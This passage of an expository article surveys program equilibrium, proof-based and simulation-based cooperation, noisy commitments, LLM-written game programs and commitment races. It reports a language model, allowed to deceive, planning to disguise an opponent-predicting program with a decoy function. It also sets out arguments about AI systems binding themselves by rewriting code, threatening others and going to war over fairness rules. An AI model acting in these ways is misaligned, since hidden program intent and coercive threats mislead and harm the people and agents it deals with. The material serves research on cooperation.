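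Their upper bounds are much larger. Löb's argument requires the system to verify its own proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues show that the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of length $\ell$ is at most a polynomial in $\ell$ of degree 16. Even for a proof of only $\log_2 k$ symbols, $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ stays below $k$ only once $k$ exceeds about $2^{108}$, a number with 33 digits. The bound is loose, so cooperation may begin at a much smaller $k$.

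Even a much smaller $k$ could be too large to search. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are $10^{100}$ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they prove what these programs do instead of running them.

### Outcomes that a computer has checked

They wrote these proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Critch and colleagues had assumed that their proof system met certain efficiency conditions, whereas Duclaux and colleagues specify a system and prove what they need about it. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. This doesn't weaken the results, because the kernel rejects invalid steps no matter who writes them. A reader still has to trust ten definitions, such as those of proof length and running a program, and the software library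 they depend on.

Some of the results for DupocBot are as follows:

| Opponent | DupocBot plays | Opponent plays | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | D | D | every $k$ |
| Always cooperates | C | C | every large $k$ |
| DupocBot | C | C | every large $k$ |
| CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | D | C | every $k$ |
| CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot | C or D | C | unknown which |

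Critch and colleagues left the match between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem. Exchanging C and D throughout the programs and proofs solves it. The formal system treats the two actions alike, so every proof becomes another valid proof of the same length. The exchange also turns each bot into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. If player 2 submitted CupodBot in the base game and player 1 submitted DupocBot, he would get 10 and she would get 0.

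Two DupocBots cooperate for large $k$, so by the same exchange, two CupodBots defect, even though each would cooperate by default.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example from Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch and colleagues wrote that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but for large $k$ it defects against everyone. If it defects, the statement is automatically true because its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Since specialists misjudged a rule this short, a company or government that adopts such a rule should not rely on its intuitive meaning.

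The last row of the table depends on an unsolved problem in logic. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails. To verify this, DupocBot must prove, within $k$ symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols fails. Such a proof may need more than $k$ symbols. Whether it fits is related to how many symbols the system needs to prove that none of its own proofs up to a given length ends in a contradiction, and that number is unknown. If the proof doesn't fit, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

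The problem also affects PrudentBot, a program designed to improve on DupocBot. When player 1 submits DupocBot against a program that always cooperates, he gets 3, although he could safely have taken 10. PrudentBot takes the 10 because it cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. Bárász and colleagues let their PrudentBot check this second condition in a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited proofs in a single system. Whether that version cooperates with its own copy, or with DupocBot, depends on another proof that a search fails.

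Duclaux and colleagues also used their results to study which equilibria a population of programs might reach. They took eight programs and a symmetric prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, in others they never do, and in one they both cooperate 11 times in 18. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

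This suggests that bad equilibria may be less of a threat when players can adjust their programs over time, but the result depends on which programs are available and how the unresolved matches turn out. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the difficult proofs don't fit within the limit. Under that assumption, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation when the library had ten programs. With the original eight programs and the assumption that the difficult proofs do fit, the share was 95.9%.

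### Running the other program

Proof search works only if it is possible to prove things about the opponent's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues note that this may be difficult or impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. Running the network is much easier, so a program could simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But if both players submit such a program, the simulations never end.

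Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that occasionally cooperates without checking:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against me
    copy its action
```

If both players submit this program, some run in the chain eventually cooperates without simulating anything. Every run above it copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

Let $N$ be the expected number of runs in a chain, counting the first. The first run always happens, and with probability $1-\varepsilon$ it starts another chain of the same expected length:

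$$N = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)N, \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a chain takes 100 runs on average, and about one chain in 150 takes more than 500. A larger $\varepsilon$ saves time but makes defection more attractive. If player 1 always defects in the base game, player 2's program still cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$, so player 1's expected payoff is $1 + 9\varepsilon$, which is only 1.09 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

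A better deviation for Player 1 is to submit a program that ignores its input and cooperates with probability 2/3, using fresh random numbers each time it runs. Player 2's program copies the choice it simulates, which is cooperation about two thirds of the time. But the simulated choice is independent of his real one, so she sometimes cooperates when he defects. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, his expected payoff is about 3.68, compared with 3 from steady cooperation, and hers is about 2.33. No value of $\varepsilon$ prevents this, so a pair of copying programs is not an equilibrium in the base game.

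Copying fails here because player 1 gains so much from defecting alone. If (D,C) gave him 5 instead of 10, always cooperating would be his best reply for any small $\varepsilon$. DupocBot is safe from this deviation even in the base game, because nobody can prove that a program whose choice depends on a coin toss will cooperate.

### More players and shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues explain that Oesterheld's programs behave like players in a repeated game who remember only the opponent's last action. These programs support fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, even with two players.

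With three players, the simulations may never finish. Suppose each program stops with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new runs on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the average is 1.98, so the number of runs nearly doubles at each level, and the process has about a 1% chance of ever ending.

A program could avoid this by simulating one opponent at random, but then it may not identify the right player to punish. In the three-player game of Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has to take 3 from the right defector. If player 2 defects in his program's simulation, she may have defected unprovoked, or she may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

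Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Their program works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$, and calls this $T$.
2. If $T$ is 0, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the sequence, which give smaller values of $T$.
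4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game with $T$ past rounds and chooses its action accordingly.

No chain of simulations can then be more than $T$ levels deep, and player 1's program can identify who defected first. The program also checks whether an opponent has read private random numbers, so that it can punish independent coin tosses, which defeat simple copying. It checks only whether the opponent read the numbers because, by Rice's theorem, it can't always determine whether they affected the opponent's choice.

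With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax value. In the base game, this includes (3, 3) and every deal that gives player 2 slightly more than 1. The sum of payoffs can therefore come as close as the players like to $8\tfrac23$, the highest sum that player 2 would accept.

A player who runs the program exactly as written can repeat the same simulations many times. With $n$ players, the computation takes $(n+1)^T$ runs. Two players who draw $T = 20$ would need about 3.5 billion runs, but only 41 of them are different, so storing the results would remove almost all the work.

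Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't need shared random numbers, for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. Their three-player game has this form, but the base game doesn't, because player 2's cooperation adds 3 to player 1's payoff if player 1 cooperates and 9 if player 1 defects. They also prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation can't in general achieve everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Exactly which equilibria remain possible is an open question.

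### When computing time reduces the payoffs

A hundred simulations do no harm if running time doesn't affect payoffs. Fortnow instead lets payoffs shrink as the programs take longer to run. If each step multiplied a payoff by 0.999999, a million steps would reduce the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation to about 1.1, barely more than the players could get by defecting at once.

A folk theorem holds in Fortnow's model, using the joint lotteries and harsh punishments that his programs allow. The programs that support it run each other's code only if their texts differ, so they compute little when everyone follows the agreement. The players therefore lose little if each step of computation discounts their payoffs only slightly.

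But as Critch remarks, Fortnow's programs are fragile in the same way as the matching program. DupocBot tolerates differences in wording, but its search takes so long that almost any discount would wipe out the payoff. Oesterheld's program falls between Fortnow's programs and DupocBot, and its running time depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how long the opponent takes to run.

### Language models that write the programs

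Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the strategies after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It still scored 84% when they replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string.

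So the models did more than recognise familiar names, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that writing about these strategies in the training data may have influenced the programs the models wrote later. The models made more mistakes about strategies that randomise. The test also left out the hardest part of a program game, which is predicting a program that is itself trying to predict another. The opponent in the test was always a program that cooperates regardless.

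In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of a game and could read each other's current code while playing. Each copy then received the results and its opponent's previous program, and wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each of ten independent runs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three objectives. Some only had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some were allowed to deceive. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2.

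All three types generally did best against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the models with permission to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. One of these models planned to disguise a program that predicted its opponent's next move in the Coin Game as a simple rule for chasing coins. The plan included an unused decoy function, but the finished program contained the prediction without the decoy. It also relied on a copy of the opponent's rule from the previous program, so it would have predicted badly if the opponent had changed that rule.

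In both games, programs examined their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple strategies that cooperate first and then respond to what the opponent has done. Such strategies can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, so the experiment provides little evidence that access to the code produced the cooperation.

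Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types.

A smaller test came closer to the original problem with exact matching. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, working separately, each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs even if their texts differed. Across ten pairs of programs, each playing twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, 305 of the 306 moves in the next round were also cooperative.

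These programs did much better than exact matching would have, since two independently written texts would almost never be identical. But the instructions also encouraged the models to cooperate at the start and suggested copying the opponent's last move as a fallback, and that advice alone could produce much of the cooperation. The programs played only against others written to the same instructions, so the test doesn't show whether they would have recognised a program that looked similar but defected.

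## Seeing only part of the other side's commitment

In a program game, each program receives the other's complete text. Most commitments are harder to see. A company may hear only a rumour about the size of a rival's new factory, have to pay an analyst to find out, or learn the size only after building its own factory.

### A first move that the other side may misread

Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. Firm 1 chooses its quantity first. If firm 2 sees that firm 1 will sell $q_1$, its best reply is to sell $(12 - q_1)/2$. Knowing this, firm 1 does best by committing to 6. Firm 2 replies with 3, the price is 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. If they chose at the same time, each would sell 4 and earn 16. Firm 1's visible commitment therefore raises its own profit by only 2 and lowers firm 2's profit by 7.

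Bagwell found in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates this advantage. Suppose firm 2 gets a report of firm 1's quantity that is occasionally wrong, and any report is possible whatever firm 1 does. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 will sell 6, it will treat any other report as an error and still sell 3. But then firm 1 could sell 4.5 and earn 20.25, so selling 6 can't be part of an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every predictable quantity except 4, however rare the errors are.

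A small cost of looking has a similar effect. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that if the second mover has to pay a little to see the first move, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if that move were hidden. Their examples include quantity competition, as here, and price competition between firms with differentiated products. If firm 2 already knows what firm 1 will do, it has no reason to pay to look, and then firm 1 has no reason to keep to 6.

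These arguments rely on firm 2 being able to predict firm 1's choice exactly. Randomising can make the report worth reading again. Suppose firm 1 can sell only 4 or 6, and firm 2 only 3 or 4:

| | Firm 2 sells 3 | Firm 2 sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 sells 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| Firm 1 sells 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If the report is wrong 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which firm 1 sells 6 with probability 0.99. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be true or false, so firm 2 is indifferent between its two replies. If firm 2 responds to that report by selling 4 about 51% of the time, firm 1 is indifferent too and earns about 17.97, almost as much as with perfect observation. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens made this reply to Bagwell in 1997. But it is still also an equilibrium for both firms to sell 4, so the first mover can no longer count on its advantage.

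With only two quantities, randomising also solves the problem of costly looking. It no longer works if firm 1 can choose any quantity. Suppose firm 2 looks with probability $r$ and otherwise sells $m$ on average. Firm 1 then expects to earn

$$q_1\bigl(12 - 6r - (1-r)m\bigr) - \bigl(1 - \tfrac{r}{2}\bigr)q_1^2.$$

This expression has a single peak, so firm 1 has one best quantity and won't randomise. Firm 2 can work out that quantity without looking, so it saves the fee, and each firm sells 4.

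Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value under weaker assumptions about rationality. One example is quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. If firm 1 might make a mistake, firm 2 can't be sure what it did and has a reason to check.

### When programs receive an imperfect report

Unlike Firm 2, which can ignore a report, a program has to respond as its text prescribes, so a conditional commitment can tolerate some noise. Suppose both players in the base game submit the same program, which cooperates if a report indicates that the two programs are the same and defects otherwise. Both programs receive the same report, which is wrong with probability $e$. Player 1 expects $3 - 2e$ if he keeps to this program, since a wrong report lowers his payoff from 3 to 1. If he submits one that always defects, he expects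 $1 + 9e$, since a wrong report then raises his payoff from 1 to 10. He therefore keeps to the agreement if $e$ is at most 2/11, or about 18%. Player 2 gains less from defecting alone, so she would keep to it at error rates of up to 40%.

*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) develops a related idea. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives a single number that measures how similar the two programs are, and uses it to choose an action or a lottery over actions. If only identical programs can get a perfect score, this number is enough to run the matching program without either program reading the other's text.

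A looser standard of similarity would tolerate small differences in wording. But if the score counts changed characters, Player 1 can fool it as easily as a keyword search, by replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the agreed program. A score based on how the programs behave would catch this change.

Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a general condition. In their model, a program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. A transparency map $\tau$ determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the map assigns probability 1 to the true program, this is the standard program game. If every opponent produces the same belief, the belief gives no information about which program the opponent submitted, and the players are effectively playing the base game.

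A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could switch to one that plays any action they like and leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. Suppose player 2's program can see only which company wrote player 1's program, and every company sells both a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Player 1 can then switch between them without affecting what player 2's program does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. In this example, the outcome is mutual defection. Testing the other program on only some inputs has the same weakness, because a player can change what their program does on the rest.

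### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of transparency, using the eight programs and the prisoner's dilemma from their study of populations. They adapted each program to act on a belief about which opponent it faces. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the opponents the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold $\alpha$, which they call caution.

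This makes even careful programs exploitable. The original DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the adapted version can cooperate despite a 20% chance that its opponent is a defector.

To generate the beliefs, they measured the distance $d$ between every two programs and gave each candidate $\pi'$ a probability that falls with its distance from the true opponent $\pi$:

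$$\tau(\pi)(\pi') \propto e^{-d(\pi, \pi')/T}.$$

A lower $T$ concentrates the belief on programs close to the true one, where distance is measured in two ways. Behavioural distance counts the opponents against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger.

They expressed transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that a random draw from the belief would remove on average. Eight equally likely programs represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 removes 1.5 bits. They computed the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution, and repeated their population simulations. For the six higher levels of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

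| Caution $\alpha$ | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With behavioural distance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population ends there above this threshold. Below it, populations nearly always end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle between programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

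These results assume, as before, that certain difficult proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. If the proofs do fit, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but there is no single threshold, and cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency.

The thresholds also depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs. Each program receives the whole distribution over possible opponents, and the true opponent is always the most likely candidate because every other program is some distance away from it. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The experiment therefore shows how much certainty these cautious programs require, and a program that used the same beliefs better could cooperate with much less. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows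 more equilibria.

### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, also from 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who can give up some utility to simulate an opponent. Simulation doesn't help a player in the prisoner's dilemma who is otherwise free to choose, since defecting is better whatever the simulation shows. It can help in games where one player would like to trust the other.

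Suppose an investor can lend money to a borrower who uses a program to decide whether to repay. If she lends and the program repays, both gain 2. If the program keeps the money, the borrower gains 5 and she loses 4. Without simulation, she doesn't lend, because the borrower would choose a program that keeps the money. Now suppose she can pay 0.1 to simulate the program before deciding. She can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because the borrower would then always choose a program that repays, and she could save the fee. In one equilibrium, she simulates 60% of the time and otherwise lends without checking. The borrower randomly chooses between a program that repays, with probability 0.975, and one that doesn't, and a simulation reveals which one she faces. On average, the borrower gains 2 and she gains 1.85, so both do much better than without simulation. In another equilibrium, the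 borrower's program never repays and the investor neither simulates nor lends.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. If a borrower could commit to a program that accepts only loans on terms terrible for the investor, an investor known to check would see this and might accept those terms. She would have been better off if everyone knew she couldn't check. Similarly, firm 2 earns 9 when it can see firm 1's quantity and 16 when it can't.

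### Responding a little to a small change

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers, which is closer to how people train neural networks. Each player picks a number $\theta_i$ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_{-i})}}.$$

The coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. At $\gamma = 0$ neither player responds, and selfish learning leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

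Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises his number slightly, he cooperates a little more, which costs him something, but player 2 also cooperates more, by $\gamma$ times as much. In a symmetric game, let $R$ be the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from defecting alone and $S$ from cooperating alone. Raising the number pays if $\gamma$ exceeds

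$$\gamma^* = \frac{T + P - R - S}{R + T - P - S}.$$

For a prisoner's dilemma with $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is 3/7. When Todorov and colleagues let players adjust their numbers step by step to raise their own payoffs, cooperation took over near this value. In the base game, the same calculation gives thresholds of 2/3 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. With a coupling between these two values, she would start to cooperate more and he would start to cooperate less.

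This threshold predicts which way learning starts, but learning can still reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium. At $\gamma = 0.7$, well above 3/7, players near the midpoint learn to cooperate. But once both numbers are at 5, a player could drop to −5 and cooperate only 18% of the time, while the other's program would still cooperate 82% of the time. This would raise that player's payoff from 3 to about 3.9. At $\gamma = 1.5$, such a drop would make the other program defect too, and Todorov and colleagues found that full cooperation is then an equilibrium.

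The model also assumes that players read each other's numbers perfectly and respond with a strength fixed in advance. When Todorov and colleagues let small neural networks learn the response as well, the networks reached high welfare if they started with a strong enough response, but not reliably if they started with none.

### Commitments made without seeing the other's

Sometimes players know all the payoffs but must commit before they can see what anyone else has committed to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight:

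| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6. If player 1 visibly removes his steering wheel first, player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 5. If both remove their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Removing the wheel can be reasonable even for a player who knows this might happen. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will swerve with probability $q$, he expects $5q$ from going straight and $1 + 2q$ from swerving, so going straight is better if $q$ is more than 1/3. If each driver thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, both go straight and both get 0.

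The players can crash even if their beliefs are accurate. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes straight with probability 2/3, so they crash 44% of the time. Their payoffs add up to only $3\tfrac13$ on average.

Letting programs read each other doesn't necessarily help, because people still have to write them before seeing what the other side has written. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives the first 1 and the second 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

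Player 1 might expect player 2's assistant to choose slot 2 unless it reads that his assistant will always choose slot 1, in which case it chooses slot 1 too. That program would be sensible for her because it takes advantage of a flexible opponent and avoids a clash with a stubborn one. His best response is a program that always chooses slot 1. If she reasons the same way about him, she submits one that always chooses slot 2. Each program then ignores the other's text, though it could have read it, and the meeting never happens.

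DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium: each player does as well as possible given their own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. The players would avoid the clash if they took turns making and accepting offers, as in Xiong's protocol, but this requires them to talk before anything becomes binding.

### The race to commit first

If the first visible commitment wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their current options came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they need to protect their reputation. An agent that commits early can therefore control those that learn of the commitment before making their own.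 What counts as early depends on what each agent has learned by the time it chooses, so it need not match the order in time.

All the agents would benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each has an incentive to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the danger and choose better commitments. They might do so if they took the time to think, but the incentive to go first pushes them to commit while they still understand little.

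In one of his examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. When the systems meet years later, each concludes that the other is demanding more than a fair share, and they go to war.

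The disagreement behind such a war can be tiny. In the base game, with mutual defection as the fallback, the Nash solution gives player 1 about 4.33 and player 2 about 2.43, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 4.45 and 2.38. The choice between the two rules changes player 1's payoff by about 0.11 and player 2's by about 0.05, but if each player firmly insists on the rule that favours them, both end up with 1.

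Kokotajlo acknowledges that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He expects less restraint from advanced AI systems, partly because they could bind themselves just by changing their code and might care less about their reputation. He says he is not certain the problem is big.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, has replied that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments. Suppose a woman and a man are dividing $10. She considers $5 each fair, but he demands $6. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help him, because her probability of accepting depends only on how much he demands.

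This policy also greatly reduces the harm from honest disagreements about fairness. If player 2 thinks the Nash solution is fair and player 1 demands the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, she should accept with a probability just under 29/30, so that his expected gain over mutual defection is slightly smaller than under the Nash solution. They then fail to agree about one time in thirty, whereas they would fail every time if each firmly committed to their own solution.

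But the policy works only if she sometimes refuses, even when she knows that he can't back down and that refusing will cost her money. He must also expect her to follow the policy. If he doesn't, he may still make an excessive demand, although the damage is limited. The agents in Kokotajlo's argument would always accept in her position. Yudkowsky's reply describes agents that have no reason to race each other, and it leaves open whether people will build or become such agents.

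There are two other ways to deal with a race. One is to wait and see. Suppose a driver who commits now gets 5, unless the other has already committed, in which case both get 0. A driver who waits gets 1 by swerving if the other has already committed, and 3 otherwise. Waiting is better if the chance that the other has already committed is above 2/3.

The other is for player 2 to avoid finding out about player 1's commitment. If player 1 knows she can't learn of it, he gains nothing by committing early. This protects her from being bullied but makes collisions more likely, since two drivers who both refuse to look must each choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

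### Renegotiating after a collision

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let players bargain as hard as they like but add a procedure for cases where their demands are incompatible. The procedure builds on safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how everybody plays in a way that leaves nobody worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have.

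In the simplest version, each player submits a program like this:

```
work out what both default programs would do
if that outcome is inefficient and both of us name the same improvement:
    play my part of the improvement
else:
    play my default
```

Players can make their default as stubborn as they want. Adding this procedure leaves a player no worse off, provided the other program doesn't treat them worse for having it. The two stubborn assistants could still insist on slots 1 and 2 but agree to meet in slot 3 if they would otherwise miss each other.

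But both programs have to name the same improvement, so the players could end up in the same disagreement again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of improvements it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap; if not, the defaults apply. Each player's set can also depend on the other's. Without this, player 1 might include slot 3 in case player 2 is stubborn, and the rule might then select slot 3 even when player 2 is more flexible and would have accepted something better for player 1.

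The payoff they guarantee is the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2 and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff each player gets in these outcomes is 1, so that is each player's Pareto meet minimum.

To reach it after a missed meeting, player 1 adds to his set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and himself between 1 and 3. Player 2 adds every outcome that gives player 1 exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. The additions overlap only at slot 3, where both get 1. Because each player's additions give the other only that minimum, neither has a reason to hold out for the other's additions instead of a better deal.

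By the theorem, if a subjective equilibrium gives any player less than this minimum, the players can all extend their sets in this way. Each player still does as well as possible given their beliefs, and everyone gets at least the minimum. The players don't need to agree on a particular improvement in advance.

The result requires players to be certain of two things about the programs they might face. First, a program that never renegotiates must respond to a renegotiating program exactly as it would to that program's default. Second, if one player extends their set as described, the other player's set may change only by gaining some of the same outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that punishing such an extension would be pointless, since it adds no outcome that makes the other player better off at the first player's expense.

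DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players will choose the larger set, and that adding outcomes everyone likes at least as much never makes the selection rule pick something worse for anyone. The programs must read each other exactly and recognise which of them follow the procedure. Players can therefore choose their commitments without seeing each other's, but their programs still need full transparency when they run. They leave less transparent settings to future work.

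The guarantee's value depends on the game. In Chicken, it ensures that each driver gets at least 1, the payoff from swerving while the other goes straight. In the base game it adds nothing, because player 1 gets zero in one efficient outcome and player 2 gets zero in another, while both can already secure 1 by defecting. The guarantee protects players who make incompatible demands, but it does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

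Protection against a crash may also encourage tougher bargaining. Without it, going straight in Chicken is better than swerving only if the other driver swerves with a probability $q$ above 1/3. Suppose both drivers know that renegotiation will replace any crash with a payoff of 1 each. Player 1 now expects $1 + 4q$ from going straight and $1 + 2q$ from swerving, so going straight is never worse. If both go straight and can agree on nothing better than the minimum, each gets 1, which is less than the $1\tfrac23$ they would average in the randomised equilibrium without protection. Renegotiation never hurts players if their default programs stay the same, but it may lead them to choose more aggressive defaults.

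Players can still fall well short of an efficient deal, even if they renegotiate many times. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that repeat the procedure for a fixed number of rounds, starting each round from the result of the last. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will gradually concede until player 1 has almost everything he wants. His best plan is to concede only a tiny amount in each round and wait. If she believes the same about him, both make tiny concessions and finish only slightly above the minimum. Every round makes both better off, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the total gain can be arbitrarily small, however many rounds there are. In the meeting example, the players could finish with barely more than 1 each, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have given each of them 2 on average.

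## Finding the best deal and the threat that supports it

The two programmers can find the best acceptable deal with a few lines of algebra because their game has only four outcomes. If 100 programmers each chose whether to cooperate or defect, there would be about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ outcomes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Checking every outcome would be infeasible even if every fact were public and every promise binding.

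### Easy and hard problems

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, a problem twice as large takes eight times as long. Trying every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices takes $2^n$ steps, so each extra choice doubles the time.

For many problems, nobody knows a method that always avoids this explosion, although a solution is easy to check. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, give the example of satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)" is true if $x$ is true and $y$ is false. That choice is a certificate, because anyone can use it to confirm quickly that the answer is yes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in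 which every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These problems include everything in NP, as well as questions about long sequences of moves and countermoves.

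These labels describe worst cases. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, follow the usual convention of measuring a method by its longest running time on any input up to a given size. A problem can therefore be NP-hard even if most cases people meet are easy. Conitzer and Sandholm note that some methods for finding Nash equilibria take exponential time on certain games but are often quite fast in practice.

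### When the whole payoff table fits on paper

Suppose somebody has written out the payoffs for every outcome. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that an agreement gives to outcome $a$. The best deal that everybody will accept is the solution to

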